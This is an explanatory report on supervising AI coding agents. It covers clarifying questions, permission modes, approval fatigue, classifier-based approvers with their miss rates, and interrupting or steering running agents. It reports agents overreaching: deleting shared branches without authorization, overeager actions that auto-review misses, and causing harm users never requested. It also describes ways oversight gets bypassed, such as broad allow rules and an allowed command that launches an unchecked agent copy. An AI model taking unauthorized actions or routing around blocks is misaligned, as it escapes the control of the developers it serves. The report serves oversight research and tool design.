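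An answer may still leave some chance of error. A question that lowers that chance from *p* to *p′* saves (*p* − *p′*)*R*. Asking which file should hold the pagination code might leave the chance of building the wrong kind of pagination at 20%, so it would save no rework. The same formula applies to reading a plan. Four minutes spent on a plan that reads "add pagination" are wasted, because the developer learns nothing about which kind the agent will build.

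*Q* depends on when the agent asks. During planning, the developer is present and expects questions, so answering one might take a minute, and the break-even chance falls to about 3%. An hour into an unattended run, *Q* also includes the time the developer takes to switch from other work and the time the agent sits idle waiting for a reply. *R* varies even more. A 1% chance of losing 30 hours of work is an average loss of 18 minutes, so a 4-minute question is easily worth asking. For data that nobody can restore, a fixed rule that requires approval makes more sense than an estimate in minutes.

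*p* is the hardest number to estimate. In the real pagination session, the agent agreed to the request without noticing a second meaning. Its estimate of *p* would have been close to zero, so under the rule it would have proceeded. Mozannar and colleagues had a related problem because they had no data marking the right moment to interrupt a user. After trying the system out, they settled on a policy of turning to the user during a run only after the system's other agents have failed. That policy would miss the infinite scroll case, because nothing fails in that case. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes getting agents to pursue the right goals in the way users want as one of the harder unsolved problems in building them.

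In experiments by Gulati and colleagues, supplying a missing goal early nearly doubled the chance of success on code-repair tasks, which suggests that a good question could help a lot. The gain would probably be smaller if the agent had to ask for the goal instead of being given it, and most real requests include one.

### How often agents ask

In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, whether it wrote nearly all of the committed code or none of it. They were surprised that this was so far below the rate in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's February 2026 study of its own usage data. According to the software vendor Cosmic, Anthropic found that on the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. In SWE-chat, by contrast, people interrupted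 more often than the agent asked.

Part of the gap arises because one figure covers hard goals and the other covers all turns. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on minimal ones. Its rate on minimal tasks was therefore below 8%, but it could still have been well above 3%.

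The two studies may also count different things. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that when Claude stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in only 13%. If the same proportions held for the most complex goals, questions about unclear requests would make up about 2% of turns on those goals.

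The settings changed too. Auto mode, now the default for many users, nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Most SWE-chat sessions date from after Anthropic's study, so auto mode may have affected some of them. The users also differ from SWE-chat's early adopters. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects this changed the mix of work in its own data. Settings can also limit questions in Codex. A change recorded in *Agent IDE*, a copy of Codex's code, made the agent's question tool available only in plan mode.

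Most requests may be clear enough that agents don't need to ask about them, so a low rate of questions doesn't prove that agents ask too few. The study of misalignment episodes by Tang and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how often a needed question was missing. In about 12% of the episodes, the agent misread a request that had left out something important. If that share is similar for command-line agents and code editors, then based on the study's rates per turn, such episodes make up about 0.6% of command-line turns and 1.6% of editor turns. The true figures are probably higher, because the study counts only misunderstandings that a developer complained about. Still, a fairly small number of extra questions could prevent most of these episodes if agents asked them in the right places. Asking more often everywhere would mostly interrupt people whose requests were already clear.

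### Where developers want to be asked

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about when an agent should check in with them. Sixty-five percent wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Both preferences make sense, since rework is hardest in critical code and an agent is most likely to guess wrong when instructions are unclear.

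Developers in the survey were also less likely to give agents high autonomy in planning than in any of the other ten activities. Only 34% did so, compared with 53% in testing.

People tended to want check-ins at the points where agents had gone wrong for them before:

| Reason for stepping in | Check-in they wanted | Among those who gave this reason | Among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task | When instructions are ambiguous | 66% | 40% |
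| It changed more than requested | When it departs from the plan | 59% | 34% |
| It took too much time or budget | When time or token use exceeds expectations | 63% | 20% |

Some of these links would appear just because some respondents tick many boxes. But that can't be the whole explanation, because only 14 of the 70 pairings of reason and check-in that Wu and colleagues tested were statistically significant. None of the 14 involved risky commands. The survey also records only what people say they want, and someone who asks for a pause at every ambiguity may tire of the questions within a week.

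Developers may want the agent to pause when instructions are ambiguous, but Claude Code's auto mode nudges Claude not to stop for questions. Anthropic notes that Claude still asks in that mode when the prompt explicitly relies on it. A developer who wants to choose between numbered pages and infinite scroll can therefore write "show me the options for pagination and let me pick" in the request, or start in plan mode.

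## Deciding which actions need approval

A plan for numbered pages doesn't list every action the agent will take to build them. The agent may edit the list component, run the tests, install a package that draws page links, add a database index to speed up counting items, and push the result to the shared repository. Developers decide which of these actions can run without their approval. They make most of these decisions in advance, when they choose a permission setting, and the rest one approval request at a time.

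### The range of settings

| Setting | What happens | For it | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | The harness pauses before most edits, commands and network access | A person can see each action before it runs | Long tasks stall, and people tire of answering |
| Allow list | Actions that match a rule run, and the rest prompt | It ends repeated questions about familiar commands | A broad rule lets almost anything through |
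| Sandbox | The operating system confines the agent to certain files and sites | The limit holds even if nobody is paying attention | It takes work to configure, and some tasks need to reach outside it |
| Classifier | A second model allows or blocks each action | It rarely interrupts, and it doesn't get tired | It makes mistakes |
| No checks | Nearly everything runs | Nothing interrupts the work | Almost nothing stops a harmful action |

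Developers can combine a sandbox with an approval policy. In Codex, the sandbox determines what a command can reach, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. With the usual settings, Codex can read and edit files and run commands inside the project folder, but it asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network.

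Anthropic points out that the harness enforces permission rules, while an instruction in the prompt only influences what the model tries to do. If a developer writes "don't push", the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode treats that message as a reason to block a push. But the harness condenses long conversations to save space, and the message can get lost. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a firm guarantee requires a deny rule, which applies in every mode.

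Allow lists are easy to make too broad. A rule that allows any command starting with "python" looks similar to a narrow rule that lets the agent run one project's tests, but it allows nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules with nearly the same effect, though it's unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules.

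*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had the same "python" rule. One person there had permanently allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no checks.

Running without checks makes sense in a container or virtual machine with no internet access, where the agent can't damage the host computer. Anthropic recommends this mode only in those environments. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in this mode, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of them are isolated.

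### Matching the setting to the action

Reversible actions need approval least. If the agent edits the list component, version control keeps the old version and the developer will see the change in the diff, so an approval prompt adds little. Auto mode allows most edits inside the project without sending them to the classifier. Running the tests in a sandbox is also low-risk if they don't touch anything outside it.

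Actions that reach outside the project are harder to sort, because the same command can be routine or serious depending on where it sends data. Pushing the pagination code to the team's private repository is ordinary work, but pushing it to a public one may permanently expose company code. An allow list of known destinations suits these actions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes this setup for the company's own staff. Codex can reach expected sites, some sites are blocked, and an unfamiliar domain requires approval.

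Reviewing destructive actions is the best use of a person's attention. A developer can let the agent add an index to a local copy of the database, but should require approval before it makes the same change to the live one. For actions the agent should never take, such as deleting customer records, a deny rule is better than a prompt that somebody might approve by accident.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 82.2% were more willing to grant access in an isolated environment. 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and one interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the C drive. More than half of the 107 (56.1%) would never grant administrator access.

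Developers apply these preferences about kinds of request unevenly to actual requests. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many similar prompts tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports involving agents and files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that script.

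The most quoted evidence of fatigue is the rate at which users approve permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them, and the company's August 2026 figure is 97%. Neither figure proves that users are inattentive. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer who refuses only the other three has the same approval rate as a bored reviewer who refuses three at random. Distinguishing them requires knowing whether people refuse the requests they should.

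Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of plans, which shows they are willing to say no to the agent. But a plan contains many choices that a user might object to, and rejecting it is the normal way to ask for changes, while there is usually nothing to revise in a single command.

The company's experiment with planted commands is much better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

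The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they probably took less care than a developer would at work. People who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, which may help explain the decline over a session. Even so, a developer would have to be several times more vigilant than the testers to catch most dangerous commands.

People block a larger share of bad requests when those requests are common and written in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those asked to review each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why their rates are so far apart, but people do have a reason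 to read the next request when they have just refused one.

Yan also tested whether rules written in advance would help. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent made a request, and then they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group blocked only 40% of excessive actions overall. Some of the strictest people saw fewer prompts because they had chosen "never", which would raise the approval rate for the prompts that were shown. But the 40% includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

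Fatigue is one reason people approve harmful actions. Another is that a prompt can leave out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

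They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, in one of four interfaces:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
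| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, it did 7.9 percentage points better than the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. The extra time is acceptable for a few important requests, but over a hundred requests a day it would probably bring the fatigue back. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products still show a raw command on a single line.

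### What 203 developers reported

The survey by Wu and colleagues, which also asked developers where they want an agent to check in, is the most detailed evidence on how people who write software for real projects handle approvals. It ran in August and September 2026 and drew 583 submissions, 492 through social media and referrals and 91 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The researchers removed 122 submissions that were incomplete, duplicated, automated or otherwise unusable, then another 251 that took less than 13 minutes on a survey meant to take 20 to 30. Finally, they read 38 suspicious responses by hand and dropped seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

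All 251 fast responses came from social media and referrals, and they made up about two-thirds of the remaining responses from that channel. Some probably came from honest people in a hurry. The main finding about approvals held in each recruitment group, so it doesn't seem to depend on the time limit.

Respondents rated how often they approved seven types of action, from reading secrets to running destructive commands, without close review. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type this way. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so, compared with 67% of the others. That difference is not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

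"At least one of seven" is an easy condition to meet. For any single type, the share of respondents who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for secrets to 36% for access to the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar web request at a glance may be sensible. The survey also didn't ask about allow lists, which change the prompts a person sees.

Developers who gave agents more autonomy generally approved more actions without close review. Wu and colleagues looked for this link between autonomy in each of 11 development activities and approval of each of the seven action types, and found it in 48 of the 77 pairings. They found no sign that these developers compensated with other safeguards. Some of the overlap is expected, since both answers reflect how much a person trusts the agent.

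Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents tended to review agents' actions less closely. Of the 147 developers aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported none. The link remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless approval could itself lead to incidents that people then know about, so the link doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

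The exception was inspecting diffs: developers who did this were less likely to approve four types of action without checking them. These were reading secrets, accessing personal or regulated data, changing deployment or production settings, and running destructive or privileged commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that people who read diffs also tend to read approval prompts.

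These results are all correlations between answers people gave about themselves at one time. Nobody watched the respondents approve anything, and people usually overstate how careful they are, so they could be approving actions without close review more often than they reported.

### A classifier as the approver

If people approve most dangerous commands anyway, a model may be better at deciding which ones to allow. Claude Code's auto mode immediately runs read-only actions and most edits inside the project. A classifier model examines most other actions, starting with a quick check that passes whatever looks clearly fine, then reasoning more slowly about the rest. It mainly checks whether the user authorized the particular action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode is designed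 to block this, because the user may have meant only the local copies.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic tested the original version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed nine of the 52 cases (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

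Nine misses in 52 cases is a rough estimate. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed miss rate (9/52), *n* is the number of cases (52), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It runs from about 9% to 30%. The interval covers only chance, and the 52 cases may also be unrepresentative. They came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed.

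Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful. The classifier would let about 1.7 of them run and block the other 8.3. It would also block about 4 of the 990 harmless actions, so roughly a third of its blocks would be mistakes.

| Who approves | Harmful actions that run, of 10 | Harmless actions blocked, of 990 | Prompts for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 | 0 |
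| A person as alert as the paid testers | 8.6 | Unknown | 1,000 |
| Auto mode, as first tested | 1.7 (0.9 to 3.0) | 4 | Only after repeated blocks |

A very careful person could beat auto mode on the first measure. But people took a median of 16 seconds per prompt with the simplest interface in the study by Hossain and colleagues, and at that rate 1,000 prompts would take about four and a half hours. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the classifier would block about four harmless ones, so around five of every six blocks would be mistakes. That would be tolerable because the agent usually has to make just one more attempt after a mistaken block.

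The newer figures come from different tests, so they don't replace the 17%. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode failed to block 11% of the planted commands. Those commands were clearly dangerous, and an agent's overeager attempt to help is probably harder to recognize. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, and the flagged sessions aren't typical, so differences in users and tasks could explain part of the gap.

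Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer unattended runs, but when it introduced auto mode, it wrote that the change was arguably a step backward for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, examines only the actions for which Codex would otherwise need approval, mostly those that would leave the sandbox. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no decision. The reviewer model approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behavior. These results make a good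 case for combining a sandbox with a reviewer model, since the sandbox removed the need for most decisions.

A classifier helps less if it only flags actions for a person to decide on. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the assistant's actions and flagged all seven excessive ones, but participants still approved those actions 46% of the time.

### Adjusting approval as the work goes on

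All these settings treat developers much alike, but Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing and planning. A system could therefore try to learn when each person wants to be asked.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype coding agent that does this. The researchers first surveyed 21 software engineers, 20 of whom had at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review.

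Hedwig checks each action the agent proposes against fixed rules first, such as never writing to a folder of production settings. If no rule applies, it calculates a score between 0 and 1 with logistic regression:

*s* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₃*x*₁₃))

Each *x* is a feature of the action, such as how many lines it changes, whether it touches security, or how often the developer has refused similar actions. Each *w* is the weight Hedwig gives that feature, and *b* is a starting value. In the demonstration, an action scoring above 0.90 runs silently. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it runs, but Hedwig marks it for the developer to review afterwards. Below 0.20, Hedwig asks the developer for approval before running it.

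After each decision the developer makes, Hedwig adjusts the weights and saves them for that project. For example, it becomes less likely to request approval for a utility file after five approvals, and more likely to do so for an API file after three refusals. The developer can also withdraw trust from one area, such as the API, without erasing the rest.

Shukla and colleagues' evaluation of Hedwig was very small, with two programming tasks, 11 file changes in total, and one run per condition. No real developer took part. Hedwig was trained on invented decisions by a cautious developer and a permissive one, and another language model judged which changes needed a check-in. For the cautious developer, Hedwig checked in six times and caught all four changes that needed it. Claude Code, given the same preferences in an instruction file, checked in twice and caught two of the four. For the permissive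 developer, no change needed a check-in, but Hedwig checked in four times and Claude Code never did.

In a separate demonstration, the weight Hedwig learned for risky kinds of change appears to have moved opposite to what one would expect. According to the paper's explanation of the signs, it moved toward automatic approval for the cautious developer and toward asking first for the permissive developer. Either the paper describes the signs wrongly or other features produced the right behavior.

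Approval fatigue could be a more serious problem for this design. Hedwig learns from approvals, so a developer who clicks "yes" without reading would train it to request approval less often. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Hedwig records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which might help it discount careless approvals, but nobody has tested this. It also doesn't yet account for whether a change can be undone, so for now a developer would need to write fixed rules for the actions where a wrong approval would do the most damage.

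## Interrupting and redirecting a running agent

A developer who lets an agent act without approval can still step in while it works. Coding tools offer three ways to do this. Stopping ends the turn at once, steering gives the agent a new instruction between two actions, and queueing holds a message until the turn is over. Steering and queueing look alike on screen because in both cases the developer types a message while the agent is busy, but the agent may do much more work before it reads a queued message.

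### Stopping, steering and queueing

| | Stop | Steer | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model reads the user's next message | At the start of a new turn | Before it chooses its next action | After it finishes the current turn |
| Tool call in progress | Ends early | Runs to completion | Runs to completion |
| Edits already made | Stay on disk | Stay on disk, and the agent can revise them | Stay on disk, and the agent builds on them |
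| Background processes | Mostly keep running | Keep running | Keep running |

Pressing Escape in Claude Code stops the agent and keeps the work done so far, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. In Codex, an interrupt ends the turn with the status "interrupted", as OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes. Neither tool undoes changes when it is stopped, so restoring files is a separate step.

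Stopping an agent while it is writing an edit to a single file should leave the file unchanged, because the harness doesn't touch the file until the model has finished writing its request. Stopping partway through a change that spans several files can break the application. For example, if the agent has changed what the API returns but hasn't yet updated the page that reads it, the application stays broken until somebody finishes or reverts the change. Interrupting a command that writes many files, such as a package install, can also leave a partial result.

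Interrupting an agent doesn't necessarily stop the commands or other agents it started. Agents often run long commands, such as development servers, in the background. Since a change recorded in *Agent IDE*, Codex leaves these processes running after an interrupt, and the developer has to end them with a separate command, "/stop". In Claude Code, the user kills background subagents (helper agents started by the main agent) by pressing a dedicated key combination twice within three seconds. A developer who interrupts an agent because a script is out of control should therefore check that the script has stopped too.

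The most important detail in steering a running agent is when the new instruction takes effect. In Codex, pressing Enter during a run adds the instruction to the current turn, and pressing Tab queues it for the next one, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*. Amazon's coding agent Kiro steers by default and lets the user switch to queueing. According to Kiro's *Queue steering*, the agent reads a steering message at the next safe point, without interrupting an action in progress.

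Anthropic's *Interactive mode* confusingly describes a message typed while Claude Code is running as "queued". If tool calls are running, the model receives the message as soon as they finish, within the same turn, so this counts as steering in the sense used here. Shell commands and most of Claude Code's own commands wait until the turn ends. A developer who wants an ordinary message to wait as well can begin it with "when you've finished".

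Steering messages wait for the running tool call to finish, so typing "stop" and pressing Enter may not stop the agent in time. If the agent is halfway through a database migration, the model receives the message only after the migration has finished. For anything urgent, the developer needs the stop key. The delay can also cover several tool calls. *Queue steering*, from the documentation for another agent program, OpenClaw, describes a runtime that completes the whole batch of tool calls the model has requested before it checks for new messages.

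Pressing Ctrl+Enter in Claude Code also delivers waiting messages immediately. If the agent is running a shell command that can move to the background, the harness moves it there and the model receives the message in the same turn. The command keeps running, so Ctrl+Enter doesn't stop a harmful command either.

Tools also differ in what they do with waiting messages when the user stops the run. Suppose a developer has queued "then deploy it", notices a mistake, and presses Escape. Claude Code sends the waiting message right away, so the agent may start deploying the faulty version. Kiro also sends a waiting steering message as a new prompt, which suits a developer who wants the agent to switch to a correction. Codex puts waiting messages back in the input box, according to *tui* (Cunningham, 2026), a change to its terminal interface. A smaller agent deletes them to keep them from "firing"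 unexpectedly after a cancelled turn, according to its documentation, *Keyboard shortcuts*.

Codex's choice seems safest, because the developer loses no text and nothing runs until they press another key. In Claude Code, the developer can get the same protection by first pressing the Up key, which moves queued messages back to the input box.

### When a stopped agent carries on

To stop a run, the harness has to end the work and tell the model that the user ended it. Codex at one time did only the first. According to OpenAI's *fix* to Codex's code, when a user interrupted a turn, the harness recorded the event for itself but added nothing to the conversation that the model could read. On the user's next message, the model received a history of unfinished work with no sign that the user had stopped it. It could then resume the work or repeat actions it had already taken, such as reopening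 pull requests.

The model relies on the text in its prompt, where an interrupted task looks much like one still in progress, so the agent wasn't defying the user in this case. OpenAI fixed this by adding a hidden message to the history that marks the turn as aborted. It also added a test to catch the fault if it returns.

The marker shows the model that the turn ended but not why, so the developer still has to give the reason. The developer may have stopped the run because the approach was wrong, because the command was slow, or to answer the phone. If the next message is only "ok, continue", the agent may reasonably go back to the approach the developer disliked.

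### Redirecting an agent that installs the wrong library

Suppose the developer has asked for numbered pages on a list. The agent has changed the API so that it returns 20 items at a time along with the total number of items. Now the developer sees it installing a library for infinite scroll.

If the developer steers, the install finishes and the agent reads the correction before it writes any code that uses the library. This leaves one unwanted package, which the agent can remove with a single command. Steering is probably the best choice in this case, since the install does little harm and code written around the wrong library would be harder to undo.

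If the developer stops the run, the install ends early and may leave the package folder incomplete. The agent then does nothing until the developer writes to it. Stopping is better if the package looks suspicious, for example if its name is a misspelling of a well-known one, because some packages run their own code during installation. It's also better if the developer notices something is wrong but needs a few minutes to work out what. Steering would leave the agent working on the wrong approach in the meantime.

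If the developer queues the correction, the agent builds the scrolling list, perhaps writes tests for it, and reports success before reading that the developer wanted page numbers. Queueing suits requests that don't affect the current work, such as "when you've finished, update the documentation".

Codex's steering also can't change the agent's permissions. A steering message adds text to the turn, but the protocol other programs use to control Codex doesn't let it change the sandbox, model or working folder. A developer who realizes during a run that the agent has too much access should stop it and start a new turn with tighter settings.

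A good redirecting message for this case might read:

> You're installing an infinite-scroll library, but I want numbered page links below the list. Remove that package and use the pagination component in our shared folder. Keep the API changes, including the total count.

A clear correction states the error, the wanted result and the work to keep. Suppose an agent has changed an API and installed an infinite-scroll library, but the user wanted numbered pages. "Wrong library" would be quick to type, but the agent might respond by installing a different infinite-scroll library. "No, I wanted numbered pages" gives the result but doesn't make clear whether the API changes were part of the mistake, so the agent might delete them and write nearly the same code again. The earlier request and the agent's work both remain in the prompt, so the message has to make clear which parts still apply.

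Gulati and colleagues found that models can make good use of information that arrives midway through code-repair tasks. But the messages in those experiments only supplied information missing from the instructions. Redirecting an agent means asking it to abandon something it has chosen and begun, which may be harder.

### Why developers step in

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. But participants in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely monitored agents live. The survey took place a year after the interviews, which may explain some of the difference, and people may also describe a quick glance at the screen as watching.

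Respondents chose their reasons for intervening from a list and could pick several:

| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

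Danger ranks last among these reasons. Risky commands may be less common than misunderstandings, and approval prompts or sandboxes may block or contain many of them before anyone has to intervene. The infinite-scroll library example fits the top two reasons.

The percentages count developers, so they don't measure how often each problem occurs. A developer who had to stop a destructive command once could give the same answer as one who does it weekly. Anthropic counted individual interruptions in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. A model read 500,000 of them from Claude Code and grouped the reasons. In 32%, the user stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

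Some interruptions weren't complaints. In 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7%, the user wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing or committing the code. Changed requirements caused 5%. The published reasons add up to 68%, so nearly a third of interruptions had some other cause or an unclear one. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how often agents make mistakes.

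### Whether experienced users supervise better

Anthropic's study also found that people interrupt Claude Code more often as they gain experience with it. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run with full automatic approval more often, in over 40% of sessions for users with 750 sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users.

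Anthropic interprets experienced users' higher rate of interruption as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it runs, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic adds that the higher rate may reflect "more honed instincts" for when to intervene.

The change of strategy is plausible, but it doesn't show that experienced users supervise better. A new user who sees the wrong library in an approval request can refuse the install, so they have no reason to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned approvals off can only object by interrupting or complaining afterwards. Experienced users could therefore interrupt more often even if both groups noticed the same mistakes.

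Longer turns offer another explanation. Anthropic raises the possibility that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input. A turn with more actions also has more points at which something can go wrong. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a typical prompt from a novice set off five actions, and one from an expert set off twelve. If new and experienced users differed by the same amount, the rates per action would be:

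- new users: 5% ÷ 5 = 1.0 interruptions per 100 actions
- experienced users: 9% ÷ 12 = 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions

On that assumption, experienced users would interrupt less often relative to the amount of work done. The comparison is only illustrative, because "expert" in that analysis means someone who knows the subject of the task, even if they are new to Claude Code.

The two groups of users may also have differed from the start. The data on experience cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published in mid-February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to interrupt on their first day than the people who tried the tool ten times and left. Following the same people over time would separate these effects.

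Evidence on whether interrupting an agent improves results is mixed. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If more interruption meant better supervision, one would expect the success rate to have fallen too, though the models and the product were improving at the same time.

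The later analysis offers some support for the idea that skilled people correct agents better. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as failed tests or a frustrated user, 15% of those rated expert ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those rated novice. Anthropic compared sessions where the work was similar in kind and value. Novices also abandoned 19% of troubled sessions with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. But the model that rated expertise based its ratings partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. The comparison is therefore partly circular, because a session with several good corrections was more likely to be rated expert.

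A fair test would plant mistakes in the running sessions of new and experienced users and count how many of them each group stops in time, much as Anthropic tested approval prompts with planted commands. The test would also have to reflect newer defaults. In early 2026, Claude Code prompted new users to approve each action, but many new users now start in auto mode and may learn to interrupt much sooner.

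Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption, according to The Decoder's report on the study. Some of those turns needed no correction, and in others the user may have missed the mistake or decided to deal with it afterwards.

### Seeing a mistake in time

Most turns are too short for interruption to save much time. The median turn in Anthropic's February study lasted around 45 seconds, so a developer who notices a mistake after 30 seconds can save only 15 seconds by interrupting. Waiting for the result is usually just as good. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, ran for over 45 minutes, so a missed mistake in one of them can waste most of an hour. An action that can't be undone may finish in less than a second, too fast for anyone to interrupt reliably.

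An agent may start adding a pagination library to an application that already has a pagination component. To catch the mistake, the developer has to see the package name while there is still time to act, and know that the component exists. A "Running command" message or a plan step labelled "add pagination" isn't enough, because neither includes the package name.

The Codex app server, which connects the agent to code editors and other programs, sends out the text of each command, its output as it runs, the status of each step in the plan, and a combined diff of every file change in the turn so far. An interface can show all of this live, but reading everything would leave a developer little time for other work. Claude Code keeps detailed tool use in a separate viewer and shortens some calls to a single line, such as "Called slack 3 times".

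A second model can also watch for things the person might miss. Claude Code has a feature called "You should know", in which a side agent rereads the conversation from time to time during longer tasks. If it finds something, such as a tradeoff that Claude made without mentioning it, it shows the user a short note. It can't read files or change what the main agent does, and the main agent doesn't see the note unless the user passes it on. It might flag the infinite-scroll library, but only if the conversation shows that the developer would object. The feature is off by default, and every check adds to the cost of the session.

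In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried showing the agent's work as a live map of the project. A model reads the code and draws a graph with up to about eight boxes, each standing for something the software does, such as "Budget Tracking & Alerts". Labelled arrows show how the parts work together. While the agent reads or edits files, the corresponding boxes blink. When the turn ends, the changed parts stay highlighted, and a tracker lists what the agent added, modified or removed. The developer can also click a box and describe a change, which the system sends to the agent as a request.

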